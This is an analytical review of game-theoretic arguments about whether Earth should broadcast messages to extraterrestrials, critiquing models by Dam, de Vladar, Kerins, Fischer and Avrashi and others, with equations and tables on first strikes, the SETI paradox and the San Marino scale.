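Yu (2015), in *The Dark Forest Rule*, reached a similar conclusion without a formal model. Yu starts from Liu's hunters and Hobbes's state of nature but ends with a revised rule, "the use of concealment to avoid unknown risks". In passages that Dam quotes, Yu warns that a discoverer can never be sure that a more advanced civilisation won't notice its attack, and that others who notice might come looking for the attacker. Yu therefore advises a civilisation that discovers another to reduce contact with the outside and not to eliminate or even observe its neighbour.

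This separates two pieces of advice that Liu's novel joins, to hide and to destroy whoever fails to hide. But they support each other. If every civilisation followed Yu's rule, nobody would attack a civilisation that revealed itself. Hiding is useful only if a few civilisations are strong or reckless enough to break the rule despite the danger of witnesses.

Jebari and Asker argue that discovering a single nearby civilisation would be reassuring. One neighbour would suggest many others, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the only other civilisation in a nearly empty galaxy were so close to us. Suppose we think it 99% likely that civilisations are rare, with an average of 0.001 within 100 light years, and 1% likely that they are common, with an average of one. The chance of having at least one neighbour is then 0.1% in the first case and 63% in the second. Finding one would raise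 the probability that civilisations are common from 1% to about 86%.

If many civilisations are nearby and humanity is still alive, something probably prevents those civilisations from attacking, Jebari and Asker continue, though they leave open what it is. Humans and the newly found civilisation could each reason this way, conclude that the other is unlikely to strike, and so avoid the Hobbesian trap.

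The inference from many neighbours to a restraint on attackers is weaker than the inference from one neighbour to many. Humanity may have survived because nobody has noticed it yet, and a broadcast would end that protection but not a real restraint on attackers. Korhonen notes that other civilisations could have found Earth earlier by looking for planets with life, which would make it hard to explain why they haven't attacked. This supports Jebari and Asker's argument, but only to the extent that others have looked and can reach us. There is also a selection effect, since a destroyed civilisation could not draw any conclusion from its fate.

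The argument starts with a discovery astronomers have not made, so it gives no assurance before Earth transmits. The argument may matter more to whoever hears the message. A listener that had found nobody before would have evidence of a neighbour, and by the same reasoning should expect others it cannot see.

### Decisions with an open list of players

Most models of a first strike assume that the players know everyone in the game. Dam's *First Attack, Final Offensive* examines how much of their advice still holds without that assumption. Of the sixteen treatments it compares, ten have a closed list of players. If the list is open, a civilisation can never be sure that it has found everyone. Someone it has missed may see the attack and respond, after a delay that depends on distance.

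In Dam's model, a civilisation wants to survive for as many time steps as possible. It has located one neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Dam first finds the best choice assuming that only these two civilisations exist. This choice gives the civilisation m more expected steps of survival than an alternative.

Now let w be the probability that an unobserved party attacks the civilisation, strikes its neighbour or helps it. Let a be the chance of surviving a step in which nobody attacks, and n the number of steps after the first. The original choice is sure to remain better, whatever else the civilisation believes about these third parties, exactly when

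w ≤ m/(m + a(n − 1))

The formula comes from comparing m with the worst loss a third party could cause. The civilisation reaches the first later step with probability a, whatever it chooses. In the worst case, the third party destroys it immediately after that step because of its choice, but would have kept it alive to the end if it had chosen differently. The civilisation then loses almost a(n − 1) expected steps. This possibility doesn't overturn the original choice as long as (1 − w) × m is at least w × a(n − 1), which rearranges to the formula above.

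Dam applies this to a neighbour that is a known aggressor and attacks at every later step, whatever the civilisation does. This should be the easiest case for striking first. The published results follow if a is 0.9, each of the neighbour's attacks succeeds 99% of the time, and each of the civilisation's own strikes succeeds 90% of the time. Over two later steps, it can expect to be present for 2.630 steps if it strikes and 1.908 if it does nothing, so m is 0.722. The limit on w is then

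0.722/(0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445

| Later steps | Limit on w if third parties may help or harm | Limit on w if they never help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.471 |
| 6 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| 200 | 0.039 | 0.474 |

The limit falls to 0.039 over 200 steps because the most the civilisation could lose by striking keeps growing with the horizon, while its possible gain stays at about seven expected steps. The gain is capped because the civilisation would probably die of other causes. But the loss keeps growing only if a benefactor could keep the civilisation alive almost indefinitely and would do so only if it didn't strike. If third parties can only do harm, the limit stays just below one half. Distance also weakens the effect. Over six later steps, the limit rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no unobserved party is close enough to respond before the fifth.

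When w exceeds the limit, striking is no longer guaranteed to be better under every belief the civilisation might hold about third parties. It may still be better under the belief the civilisation actually holds, so exceeding the limit is not by itself a reason for restraint. The same kind of limit applies to the advice to leave a peaceful neighbour alone, because an unobserved party might reward a strike or punish inaction.

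Dam gives an odd example in which a civilisation benefits from striking a harmless neighbour. A strong predator, which can make only one attack, has already found the civilisation, but a weak predator has not. The strike reveals the civilisation to the weak predator, which attacks first. The strong predator now sees a greater chance that its prey will be gone, so it uses its single attack elsewhere, where it expects a better return. With Dam's numbers, the civilisation can expect to survive 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing.

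Nobody would plan on such a coincidence, but it shows that hidden third parties don't always make restraint the better choice. Dam says that the results "recommend no course". They concern whether to strike or collaborate with a neighbour already found, not whether to broadcast. They are useful for showing the limits of advice that considers only the neighbour.

Kwan Hong Tan, whose simulation of many civilisations Dam also reviews, likewise treats the dark forest as arising in some circumstances rather than as a universal equilibrium.

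### What a sender can infer

Applying these models of attack to a decision about broadcasting requires a further inference, that whatever makes a civilisation reluctant to strike should also make being found less dangerous. The prospect of witnesses or survivors doesn't change the chance that a listener is hostile and able to strike, but it may deter some listeners who are both from attacking.

The reduction might have to be large. In the earlier example with a one-in-1,000 chance of a strike, broadcasting becomes worthwhile only if fear of the consequences stops more than nine in ten would-be attackers.

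Korhonen is cautiously optimistic about METI for a different reason. He argues that potential attackers not far ahead of humanity should fear retaliation, while those too strong to fear it could probably find Earth without a message and would have little reason to harm it. He worries more about interstellar probes than about messages, because a fast spacecraft is itself a weapon and even an accidental collision could look like an attack.

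The division leaves out civilisations that could safely destroy Earth today but expect humanity to catch up. Korhonen answers that such a civilisation would have to hurry, since humanity could have a substantial presence in space within a century or two and would then be much harder to wipe out. A listener more than about 100 light years away may already be too late. His argument is weaker for a closer listener with weapons ready. A listener with no fear of retaliation could also have motives for attacking that he sets aside, such as ideology.

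He also suggests that a hostile listener might hesitate because a weak-looking signal could be bait. A strong civilisation that wanted to find dangerous neighbours could imitate a primitive one and wait to see who attacked. A listener that suspected this would be wary of Earth's message even if nobody else existed, because deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. However, a patient listener could first watch Earth for a few centuries to see whether it looked like a decoy, so the suspicion may delay an attack without removing the danger.

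Dam makes the most direct case that a message could protect its sender. A broadcast shows that a civilisation can transmit, and so can warn others. A hostile listener then has to treat the sender as a witness to any attack, even if the sender has no weapons. Dam says the message can still harm its sender if the attacker is nearly sure of destroying the sender completely, would lose almost everything by waiting, fears nobody the sender could warn, or can hide the start of the attack.

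Earth fits several of these exceptions well. Almost all of humanity lives on one planet. Korhonen estimates that a good telescope might detect the heat of a simple interstellar probe, moving at 12% of the speed of light, only 12 to 24 hours before it struck. That might be long enough to broadcast a warning about where the probe came from, if astronomers saw it and somebody had planned for this. But humans would be warning civilisations they had never found, and the attacker might reasonably doubt that any of them was listening. It's also unclear how much the earlier broadcast would add, since any listener that had found Earth by its radio leakage would already know that humans had transmitters.

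A simulation in *Dark Forest Theory* shows how restraint and silence can coexist. In it, a hundred civilisations pass on two traits to their successors: whether to broadcast and whether to strike anyone they find. Births, deaths and mutations over 3,000 steps then determine which traits spread. When 10% of civilisations were always hostile and strikes succeeded 70% of the time, the share of the others that would strike fell to 2% or less in all twelve runs. Attackers mostly killed civilisations that had not yet found them, so they gained little safety for the risk of failure and exposure.

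Yet broadcasting almost disappeared too, falling from 70% of civilisations to 5% or less. The hostile minority made broadcasting a losing strategy, however restrained everyone else became. When Ou removed the hostile civilisations and made peaceful contact rewarding enough, most civilisations kept broadcasting. The simulation shows that a sender could be in danger even where almost nobody attacks out of fear. It can't show what a real galaxy is like, because its population is always one hundred and successors copy the survivors' strategies.

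Third parties also affect the sender and the attacker in opposite ways. Ou proves that as the number of possible witnesses grows, a strike becomes worth less to the attacker, but the case for hiding gets stronger because each witness is also a potential attacker. Which effect is stronger depends on what the attackers know. Suppose each civilisation that hears Earth has a 1% chance of being hostile and able to strike, and that each other civilisation it believes to be nearby has a 10% chance of deterring it.

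| Civilisations that hear Earth | Expected attackers if all know the true number | Expected attackers if all assume there are ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.39 |

A very crowded region is the safest place to send a message from if attackers know how many others are watching. If they are guessing, the true number does not affect their caution, and every additional listener adds to the danger. The second column of results seems closer to the situation that all these models describe, in which nobody can count the hidden civilisations. Earth could rely on deterrence only if it knew what each listener believed about the others, and a single listener that believed itself alone could be enough to make deterrence fail.

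## If everyone only listens, and how often to broadcast

Any reason Earth has for staying silent may also apply to other civilisations. If they all act on it, the galaxy could be full of civilisations listening for signals that no one sends. Zaitsev wrote in *The SETI Paradox* that "searching is meaningless if no one feels the need to transmit."

### Zaitsev's paradox

The SETI paradox is that if every civilisation listens and none transmits, no search for messages can succeed. Each civilisation may be choosing sensibly, and there is no logical contradiction in the fact that together they may get a result most of them would rather avoid.

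Zaitsev expressed the idea by adding an eighth factor, f_m, to Drake's equation. Among civilisations that have transmitters, f_m is the share that deliberately send messages. He estimated it from Earth's record, in which astronomers had run about 100 search programmes lasting several years in total but had transmitted for only 37 hours. He concluded that f_m is close to zero here and, since humanity is probably not unusual, elsewhere too.

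The comparison shows how hard a civilisation like ours would be to hear. The 37 hours of transmissions took up 0.013% of the time between 1974 and 2006, and any one target star received only part of that. A galaxy of such civilisations would seem silent even though every one of them had transmitted. The comparison doesn't measure f_m, which is a share of civilisations, not of hours, and one civilisation is a poor sample.

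*Rationale for METI* (2011) uses the paradox to explain the Great Silence, suggesting that each civilisation's own SETI leaders may have frightened it out of sending. Like any explanation that relies on every civilisation hiding, this would require near-perfect agreement. Astronomers may also have missed some signals. Grimaldi (2026) notes in *Undetected Past Contacts with Technological Species* that they have covered very little of the search space.

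The paradox applies only to messages, not to traces such as city lights and industrial pollution, which a civilisation produces whether or not it wants contact. In *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, Cortellesi (2020) therefore argues that success requires at least one civilisation not to suppress its detectable traces, of which messages are the most effective. This condition is much easier to meet, since hiding an industrial planet is harder than switching off a transmitter. But Cortellesi goes too far in arguing that being detectable implies an intent to signal, since a civilisation may never have thought about who could see it.

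Brin drew the opposite lesson from the silence. *Shouting in the Jungle* (Shuch and Almár, 2007) quotes an email in which he suggests that if advanced aliens are quiet, "Maybe they know something we don't know." Their silence is a good reason for caution if they learned of a danger independently. But if each civilisation keeps quiet because the others do, a thousand silent civilisations are no better evidence of danger than one.

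### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

*The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence* (de Vladar, 2012) is the fullest attempt to turn the paradox into a game of incomplete information. Earth and another civilisation each choose either to listen only or to listen and broadcast. The other civilisation is either communicative, meaning it wants a conversation, or belligerent, meaning it will exploit a civilisation that reveals itself. Broadcasting lowers a civilisation's payoff by c, being exploited lowers it by e, and two-way communication raises it by ρ. (Here e no longer stands for exposure.) The values in brackets use one of de Vladar's examples, with c = 1, ρ = 200 and e = 1,000.

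| Outcome | Earth's payoff with a communicative civilisation | Earth's payoff with a belligerent civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Both only listen | 0 | 0 |
| Earth listens, the other broadcasts | 1 + c (2) | 1 + c (2) |
| Earth broadcasts, the other listens | −c (−1) | −c − e (−1,001) |
| Both broadcast | ρ (200) | ρ (200) |

De Vladar begins with communicative civilisations and sets ρ at 1, so that a conversation is worth no more than a detection. With c at 1, if the other side listens, Earth gets 0 by listening and −1 by broadcasting. If the other side broadcasts, Earth gets 2 by listening and 1 by broadcasting. Listening is therefore dominant, although both sides would prefer mutual broadcasting, which gives them 1 each, to mutual silence. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The galaxy stays silent even though no civilisation is hostile, because each hopes that another will pay for the transmitter.

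If two-way communication is worth more, mutual broadcasting can be an equilibrium. This happens whenever ρ is at least 1 + c, because neither side then gains by switching off its transmitter. Mutual silence is also an equilibrium. De Vladar calls the communicative version a coordination game, in which the players mainly need to settle on the same equilibrium. *Exoplanets and SETI* (2017) likewise treats sending and searching as a cooperative game between players who cannot communicate.

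In the example, a civilisation that expects the other to broadcast gets 200 by broadcasting and 2 by listening, so mutual broadcasting is an equilibrium in the belligerent version as well. De Vladar describes this version as a prisoner's dilemma whose only equilibrium is mutual silence, but that is true only if ρ is less than 1 + c. The game here is a stag hunt, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag without help catches nothing.

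A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a civilisation would stay silent even if it were certain that the other would broadcast, whereas in a stag hunt it stays silent only because it isn't sure enough that the other will. Against a belligerent civilisation that is equally likely to listen or broadcast, broadcasting is worth (200 − 1,001)/2, or about −400, and listening is worth 1, so listening is risk-dominant. Against a communicative one, broadcasting is worth 99.5 and is risk-dominant.

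### How many others would have to broadcast

Earth doesn't know which kind of civilisation it faces. Let r be the share of civilisations that are communicative and q the chance that the other one broadcasts. If Earth broadcasts, it gets ρ when the other side does too, and otherwise loses c plus, on average, e(1 − r). Its expected payoff is

q × ρ − (1 − q) × (c + e(1 − r))

If Earth only listens, it expects q × (1 + c). Setting the two equal gives the break-even share of broadcasters:

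q\* = (e(1 − r) + c) / (e(1 − r) + ρ − 1)

Broadcasting is better when q is above q\*. If half of all civilisations are communicative, q\* is 501/699, or about 0.72. (The formula for q\* given here is de Vladar's, although one table in the paper multiplies e by r instead of 1 − r.)

| Communicative share (r) | Break-even share of broadcasters (q\*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 5% |
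| 100% | 0.5% |

The paradox can sustain itself because each civilisation should broadcast if many others do and stay silent if few do. A galaxy of almost entirely friendly civilisations could therefore remain silent simply because each of them started out expecting silence.

However, the formula favours broadcasting because it assumes that belligerent civilisations broadcast as often as communicative ones and do no harm when they do. De Vladar's reason is that mutual fear would keep both sides from revealing much, as in the Cold War. But a predator would have good reason to listen quietly, and it could also broadcast as bait. If belligerent civilisations only listen and r is 50%, Earth should stay silent even when every communicative civilisation is broadcasting, because broadcasting is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 1,001, or about −400, and listening is worth 1.

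### De Vladar's rule

Since nobody knows q or r, de Vladar lets each take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. Broadcasting then pays for some combinations of the two and not for others. He asks what fraction of the time Earth should broadcast, and finds that it is roughly

2(c + 1)/e

as long as ρ is below about e/6. If ρ is higher, Earth should never broadcast. Greater rewards from communication therefore mean less broadcasting. De Vladar admits that this is counterintuitive and explains that when communication pays so well, a civilisation can make a profit with less effort.

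He considers the result a case for METI because, even if belligerent civilisations exist, the fraction is above zero and there are many stars to apply it to. As a rough illustration, he puts the cost of a systematic messaging programme at about a billion euros and the loss from exploitation at about ten trillion, ten times an estimate of the cost of the Iraq war. The fraction is then between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. By this rule, Earth should message between 10 and 100 of the million stars covered by one sensitive survey, or only a couple if he allows for most stars having no civilisation. He also applies the rule to a survey of a trillion stars, more than three times the number in the galaxy, which would justify at least 100,000 broadcasts.

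Ten trillion is a low estimate of the loss if humanity ended, since the world economy produces roughly ten times that every year. If the loss were a thousand times greater, the rule would allow at most 0.1 messages for the million-star survey.

De Vladar also compares contact with many civilisations to a portfolio of investments. An investor can make up for one bad share with several good ones, but a civilisation destroyed after one message can't benefit from the replies to the others. If each of 100,000 broadcasts carried a one-in-a-million chance of destruction, the chance that at least one would be fatal would be 9.5%.

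### Why the rule fails

The more basic problem is how de Vladar chooses the fraction. He divides the possible combinations of q and r into those where broadcasting pays and those where it doesn't. For each region he adds up Earth's expected payoffs, weighted by probability, and he then chooses the fraction that makes the two totals equal. With c = 1, e = 1,000 and ρ = 10, the totals are:

| | Where broadcasting pays (3.8% of combinations) | Where it doesn't (96.2%) |
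|---|---|---|
| Total from always broadcasting | 0.22 | −245.72 |
| Total from only listening | 0.07 | 0.93 |

A civilisation that only listens gets a payoff of 0.07 in the first region and 0.93 in the second, for a total of 1. To make the two payoffs equal, it has to broadcast 0.35% of the time, which reduces the second payoff to 0.07 and the total to 0.14. By following the rule, Earth would therefore lose 86% of the payoff it could get by only listening, and it has no reason to want the two payoffs to be equal.

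Making payoffs equal makes sense when opponents respond to each other, as the hunters do in the world-killer game. But q and r are facts about the galaxy that don't depend on what Earth does.

De Vladar also calls the totals averages, but he doesn't divide them by the size of their regions. The listening total is larger in the second region mainly because that region contains far more combinations. Dividing by size gives a listener an average of 1.8 where broadcasting is the better choice and 0.97 where it isn't. Broadcasting would raise the higher average and lower the other, so no amount of it could make them equal. With true averages and the same uniform odds, the rule would never lead anyone to broadcast, whatever the payoffs.

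The usual approach is to choose the action with the higher expected payoff. If q and r are independent and uniform, both average one half. Broadcasting is then worth ρ/2 − (c + e/2)/2 and listening is worth (1 + c)/2, so Earth should broadcast only if

ρ > 1 + 2c + e/2

With c = 1 and e = 1,000, the threshold is 503. The advice is the reverse of de Vladar's when communication is worth little and also when it is worth a great deal:

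| Value of communication (ρ) | De Vladar's rule | Gain from broadcasting instead of listening | Choice with the higher expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | broadcast about 0.35% of the time | −246.5 | never broadcast |
| 200 | never broadcast | −151.5 | never broadcast |
| 1,000 | never broadcast | +248.5 | always broadcast |

Oddly, the rule also tells a civilisation to broadcast more often when broadcasting is more expensive. If c rises from 1 to 9, the recommended fraction rises from 0.4% to 2%. This happens because de Vladar credits a listener that hears a signal with the money it saved by not transmitting, but gives no such credit when both sides listen. Without that credit, the fraction would be about 2/e, whatever broadcasting costs.

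Maximising expected payoff can support either silence or broadcasting, depending on what share of civilisations broadcast and what share are belligerent, and nobody knows either number. The threshold of 503 assumes uniform odds, which imply that half of all civilisations are belligerent and half broadcast. Those odds are hard to defend in a paper that sets out to explain why nobody seems to be broadcasting. If q is instead 1% and r is still one half on average, ρ would have to exceed about 49,600. If q is 1% and only one civilisation in a thousand is belligerent, the threshold is 200, the value in de Vladar's example.

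### How much a transmission reveals

All broadcasts are alike in de Vladar's model, but in practice some are much easier to notice than others. The Hungarian astronomer Iván Almár proposed the San Marino scale in 2005 to rate them from 1 to 10. The rating is the sum of two terms:

San Marino index = I + C

I measures signal strength on a logarithmic scale from 0, for a signal about as strong as the Sun's own emission at the same frequency, to 5, for one more than 100,000 times stronger. Shuch and Almár chose the Sun as the baseline because a distant astronomer would struggle to separate the signal from the Sun's emission. They calculate that even at about three light years, telling Earth from the Sun at a common radio wavelength would take a dish at least 45 kilometres wide.

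C measures the character of the signal. It is 1 for a beacon without a message, such as planetary radar, 2 for a sustained message sent in no particular direction, and 3 for a special signal to chosen stars. It is 4 for a continuous broadband message and 5 for a reply to a civilisation that does not yet know about us.

Shuch and Almár (2007), in *Quantifying Past Transmissions Using the San Marino Scale*, applied the scale to real cases. The blog Centauri Dreams lists their ratings, which break down as follows:

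| Transmission | I | C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Cosmic Calls and Teen Age Message | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Planetary radar | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Invitation to ETI, a website for any alien probe nearby | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Shuch and Almár suggest that regulators could ignore transmissions rated 1 or 2 on the San Marino Scale, consider restrictions or a temporary moratorium for those rated 9 or 10, and judge the rest case by case. The SETI Permanent Committee of the International Academy of Astronautics reports in *The San Marino Scale* that it adopted the scale in 2007 as an accepted tool for analysis.

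The San Marino scale rates a transmission's exposure. Neither of its two terms refers to what a listener would do, so a transmission rated 10 could be a disaster or the best thing humanity ever did. Zaitsev therefore misdescribed the scale when he objected that it measures far-fetched consequences, whereas the Richter scale measures earthquakes that have happened.

The San Marino Scale has weaknesses even as a measure of exposure. Because its intensity term, I, is logarithmic, one extra point for character counts as much as making the signal ten times stronger. A message to chosen stars therefore counts as much as a radar beacon a hundred times more powerful, and nobody has shown that the two are equally noticeable. Shuch and Riggs (2008), in *Correcting for Interdependence of Terms in the San Marino Scale*, found a strong negative correlation between the two terms and questioned whether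 they can simply be added. The scale also leaves out distance. The Arecibo message, sent to a remote cluster, rates higher than messages that will reach nearby stars this century.

### Whether a broadcast could bring an answer

In de Vladar's model, each civilisation chooses once whether to broadcast, without seeing what the other has done. If nobody else is broadcasting, q is zero, and Earth can only lose by transmitting. But a civilisation that never sends first might still answer. According to Vidal and colleagues, the METI advocate Douglas Vakoch has argued that others may not want to transmit until we attempt contact. De Vladar raises the same possibility but leaves it for later work, because modelling it requires a game with more than one move.

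De Vladar's payoffs are symmetric, so in such a game a belligerent civilisation that hears Earth gets 2 by staying quiet and exploiting it, but 200 by broadcasting back. It would therefore rather broadcast, which leads to the strange result that Earth could transmit in complete safety. The model includes a huge loss for the victim but no matching gain for the attacker. De Vladar thinks it absurd, in most scenarios, that exploiting anyone across interstellar space would be worthwhile.

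Suppose, though, that exploitation is worth 300 to a belligerent civilisation. It then exploits Earth, while a communicative one replies. With nobody else transmitting first, silence is worth 0 to Earth and broadcasting to a listener is worth

200 × r − 1,001 × (1 − r)

which is positive if r is above 83%. If only one communicative civilisation in ten would answer, r has to be above 98%. The chance of prompting a reply therefore changes the answer from "never" to "only if almost everyone is friendly".

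Delay makes the calculation look slightly better for the sender. In the earlier example of a star 50 light years away, a reply could reach Earth 50 years before a projectile. If Earth discounts the future at 1% a year, the possible loss shrinks more than the possible gain, and the 83% threshold falls to about 75%. But it falls only because the harm would come to people living later, who would hardly accept that as a reason to transmit.

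Even peaceful contact can be unattractive if the players are not symmetric. In the model in *Broadcasting in the Dark Forest*, two civilisations that meet and survive divide their combined resources in proportion to their technology. If both start with the same resources but Earth's technology is half as advanced, Earth contributes half of the total and receives a third. A civilisation gains from such a meeting only if its technology is at least average relative to its resources. If levels of technology follow an exponential distribution, 63% of civilisations are below average, and Earth is probably one of them because most potential listeners are very old. The two-player game also leaves out the unobserved third parties in Dam's model, who might hear Earth's message or the reply.

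Some supporters of METI make a different argument. Shuch and Almár report that they ask how we can expect others to reveal themselves if we aren't willing to. This has some force as an appeal to fairness, but how well it works as a prediction depends on how similar civilisations are to each other. Earth's decision can't influence another civilisation's before the signal arrives, though it might be evidence of what others in the same position decide.

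Let p be the chance that the other civilisation makes the same choice as Earth. In de Vladar's example with r at 50%, broadcasting is worth 200p − 501(1 − p) and listening is worth 2(1 − p), so broadcasting is better if p is above 72%. Decision theorists disagree about whether Earth should treat its own choice as evidence of the other civilisation's when it cannot affect that choice. Even those who think it should would need a reason to expect p to be that high for species that have never met. Kerins (2020) instead argues in *Mutual detectability* that universal silence is unstable because civilisations differ, and some have more reason than others to transmit first.

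Cortellesi defends METI as an experiment, since it could produce the data that passive searches wait for. Astronomers would know where to look for a reply and the earliest date it could arrive, so they could watch a small patch of sky for a limited period. But only a reply would give a clear result. If none came, the target might be uninhabited, or its inhabitants might have missed the message or decided that answering was too dangerous.

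## Who should transmit first and how much to say

Two proposals fall between silence and open broadcasting. Kerins proposes a rule for which of two civilisations should transmit first. Under this rule, Earth could usually keep listening without adding to the SETI paradox, in which every civilisation waits for the others to transmit. *Identifying optimal decision-making strategies and determining effective messaging*, by the psychologists Fischer and Avrashi (2024), focuses more on what a message should contain.

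### The onus to transmit

When a planet passes in front of its star, it blocks a little of the light, and astronomers can work out the planet's size and orbit from the dips. An observer in the right place could learn the same things about Earth by watching it cross the Sun. Suppose we can see another planet cross its star and its inhabitants can see Earth cross the Sun. Each side then has evidence of a possibly habitable world, knows that the other has the same kind of evidence, and can calculate whose is better. Kerins (*The Astronomical Journal*, 2021) argues that the side with the better evidence has what he calls the onus to transmit, while the other should listen.

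His scheme has four laws: mutuality, symmetry, opportunity and superiority. Under the first three, contact is worth trying when both sides have evidence that the other may exist and both know that the evidence is mutual. Under the law of superiority, the side with the better evidence should transmit first.

That requires a measure both sides can use. Earth might have much larger telescopes than the other planet, but the other planet's inhabitants cannot know that. Kerins therefore counts only what he calls common denominator information, evidence whose quality both sides can judge. For transits, he uses the total starlight a planet blocks over time. This depends on the planet and its star and not on anyone's telescope, and the distance between the two observers is the same in both directions. Over many orbits, the blocked light is proportional to

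luminosity × (planet's radius)² / (star's radius × orbital distance)

Brighter stars are somewhat larger, and a planet has to orbit farther from them to be as warm as Earth, but these effects only partly offset the extra light. For planets of the same size and warmth, the total rises roughly as luminosity to the power 2/7. The other side therefore has better evidence about us than we have about it if

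planet's radius < luminosity^(−1/7)

with the radius in Earth radii and the luminosity relative to the Sun's.

| Star's luminosity (Sun = 1) | Largest planet whose inhabitants should transmit (Earth radii) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.7 |

For an Earth-sized planet, the onus to transmit first falls on the inhabitants if their star is dimmer than the Sun and on us if it is brighter. Kerins expects the brighter systems to be a small minority, given how common different stars are, how long they last and how often they have planets. The onus can also fall on us when the star is dim, if the planet is large enough. K2-155 d, one of the planets he considers, orbits a star with about 6% of the Sun's luminosity. For a star that dim, the onus is on us if the planet's radius is more than 1.5 times Earth's, and K2-155 d's is about 1.6 times.

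In Physics World's *Mutual detectability will improve the search for extraterrestrial civilizations*, Kerins reasons that transits would be among the first methods any planet-hunting civilisation developed. A civilisation could use them to detect Earth only from the zone where Earth visibly crosses the Sun, which another Physics World article puts at about two-thousandths of the sky, with roughly 100,000 planetary systems in it. For us to detect their planet the same way, its orbit must also be edge-on to us, which is true of about one in 215 planets like Earth. If every system had one such planet, about 470 would meet both conditions. Centauri Dreams' *Seeing Earth as a Transiting World* (2020) explains that stars also drift in and out of the zone, so the set of systems changes over time.

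The word "evidence" makes the rule sound stronger than it is. A planet with 1.5 times Earth's radius blocks more than twice as much of its star's light as Earth would in its place, but it is no more likely to have a civilisation with radio. The rule is a convention, like agreeing that the original caller should call back if the line drops.

A convention works only if both sides arrive at the same one. Kerins compares the total light each planet blocks, but the inhabitants of an Earth-sized planet around a star half as wide as the Sun might compare the share of its star's light that each planet blocks. Their planet blocks four times as large a share as Earth does, so by that measure Earth has the better evidence and should transmit, while by Kerins's measure they should. If each side used the measure by which it should listen, both would wait.

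### If one side is hostile

Kerins assumes that both sides want contact equally and sets possible danger aside. Under those assumptions, his rule settles who should pay for the transmitter. If a transmission costs 1 unit and a reply is worth 200, sending is worthwhile when the chance of a reply is above 0.5%. A civilisation that puts the chance at 1% should send and one that puts it at 0.1% should not, so it makes sense for the better-informed side to go first.

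Better evidence that a planet is habitable does much less to ease the fear of a hostile listener. As with exposure, it raises the chances of a friendly listener and a hostile one in the same proportion, so it can't make transmitting worthwhile if the expected harm already outweighs the expected benefit.

The rule could even help a predator. If the onus is on Earth to transmit first, a hostile civilisation only has to listen. It may already have watched Earth cross the Sun, but the dips in light would reveal only the planet's size and orbit, while a message would reveal that a civilisation with transmitters lives there.

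When the other civilisation is expected to transmit first, Earth risks little by listening. But a peaceful civilisation would then have to take the risk that Earth is avoiding, and it might refuse for the same reasons. Silence from a planet whose inhabitants are expected to transmit could mean that nobody lives there or that they also decided transmitting was too dangerous. Kerins is right that Earth's silence towards such planets wouldn't cause a SETI paradox if everyone followed his rule, but a frightened civilisation has no reason to follow it.

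### Betting on similarity

Fischer and Avrashi model contact as a game in which each side has two options. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side can cooperate or confront. Each gets the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both confront. If only one confronts, it gets the temptation payoff T and the other gets the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S.

Their method is called subjective expected relative similarity. Each player estimates p, the chance that the other will make the same choice as itself. If it cooperates, it expects

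p × R + (1 − p) × S

and if it confronts, it expects

p × P + (1 − p) × T

Cooperating is better when the first is larger, which rearranges to

p > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better than confronting when the probability p that the other civilisation makes the same choice is above 5/7, or about 0.71. At p = 0.8, the expected payoff is 2.4 for cooperating and 1.8 for confronting, while at p = 0.6 the figures are 1.8 and 2.6. The same rule gives the earlier finding that, with de Vladar's payoffs, Earth should broadcast if it thinks the other civilisation is more than 72% likely to do as it does.

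Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*, Fischer and Savranevski (2023) had 504 students guess in pairs whether sequences of symbols came from a basketball player or a tossed coin, so that they could get an impression of each other. Each pair then played one game for real money, with sealed choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, 73.6% cooperated when the threshold was 0.61 and 43.5% when it was 0.83. Students who rated their partner as similar also cooperated more often (64.5%) than those who didn't (46.8%).

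The effect of the threshold fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler idea that people cooperate more when they lose less by it. The effect of similarity is harder to interpret because the students rated their partners after choosing, so some may have judged their partner to be like themselves because they had already decided to cooperate. The participants were also students at one university sitting next to each other, a situation very different from interstellar contact.

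### One hundred thousand random games

To find out what humans should do when they don't know which game they are in, Fischer and Avrashi generated 100,000 two-by-two games with random payoffs from 0 to 100. In each game, they paired eleven values of p for the humans, from 0 to 1, with each of the same eleven values for the extraterrestrials, giving 12.1 million encounters. Each side made the choice that followed from its own p.

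Humans did best on average when they assumed a 50% chance that both sides would make the same choice (p = 0.5) and the extraterrestrials assumed this was certain (p = 1). In 73% of the games, no other combination of assumptions gave humans a better payoff. Fischer and Avrashi conclude that humans should plan on p = 0.5 and use any message to convince the extraterrestrials that the two sides are completely alike.

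The first half of this advice has little to do with similarity. At p = 0.5, a player averages the two possible payoffs of each option and picks the option with the higher average, as it would if it treated the other side's options as equally likely. This is a sensible way to play random games.

The second half depends partly on how the simulation defines "the same choice", which is unclear when the two sides have different payoffs. The supplement to *Identifying Optimal Decision-Making Strategies and Determining Effective Messaging* matches the options so that the two sides face problems that are as alike as possible. Extraterrestrials who assume p = 1 then compare only the two outcomes in which the choices match, and pick the one they prefer. Humans tend to prefer it too, because of how the options were matched. Another method, which minimises the differences between the two sides' payoffs,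 gives the same matching in only about 70% of the games, though the overall trends are similar.

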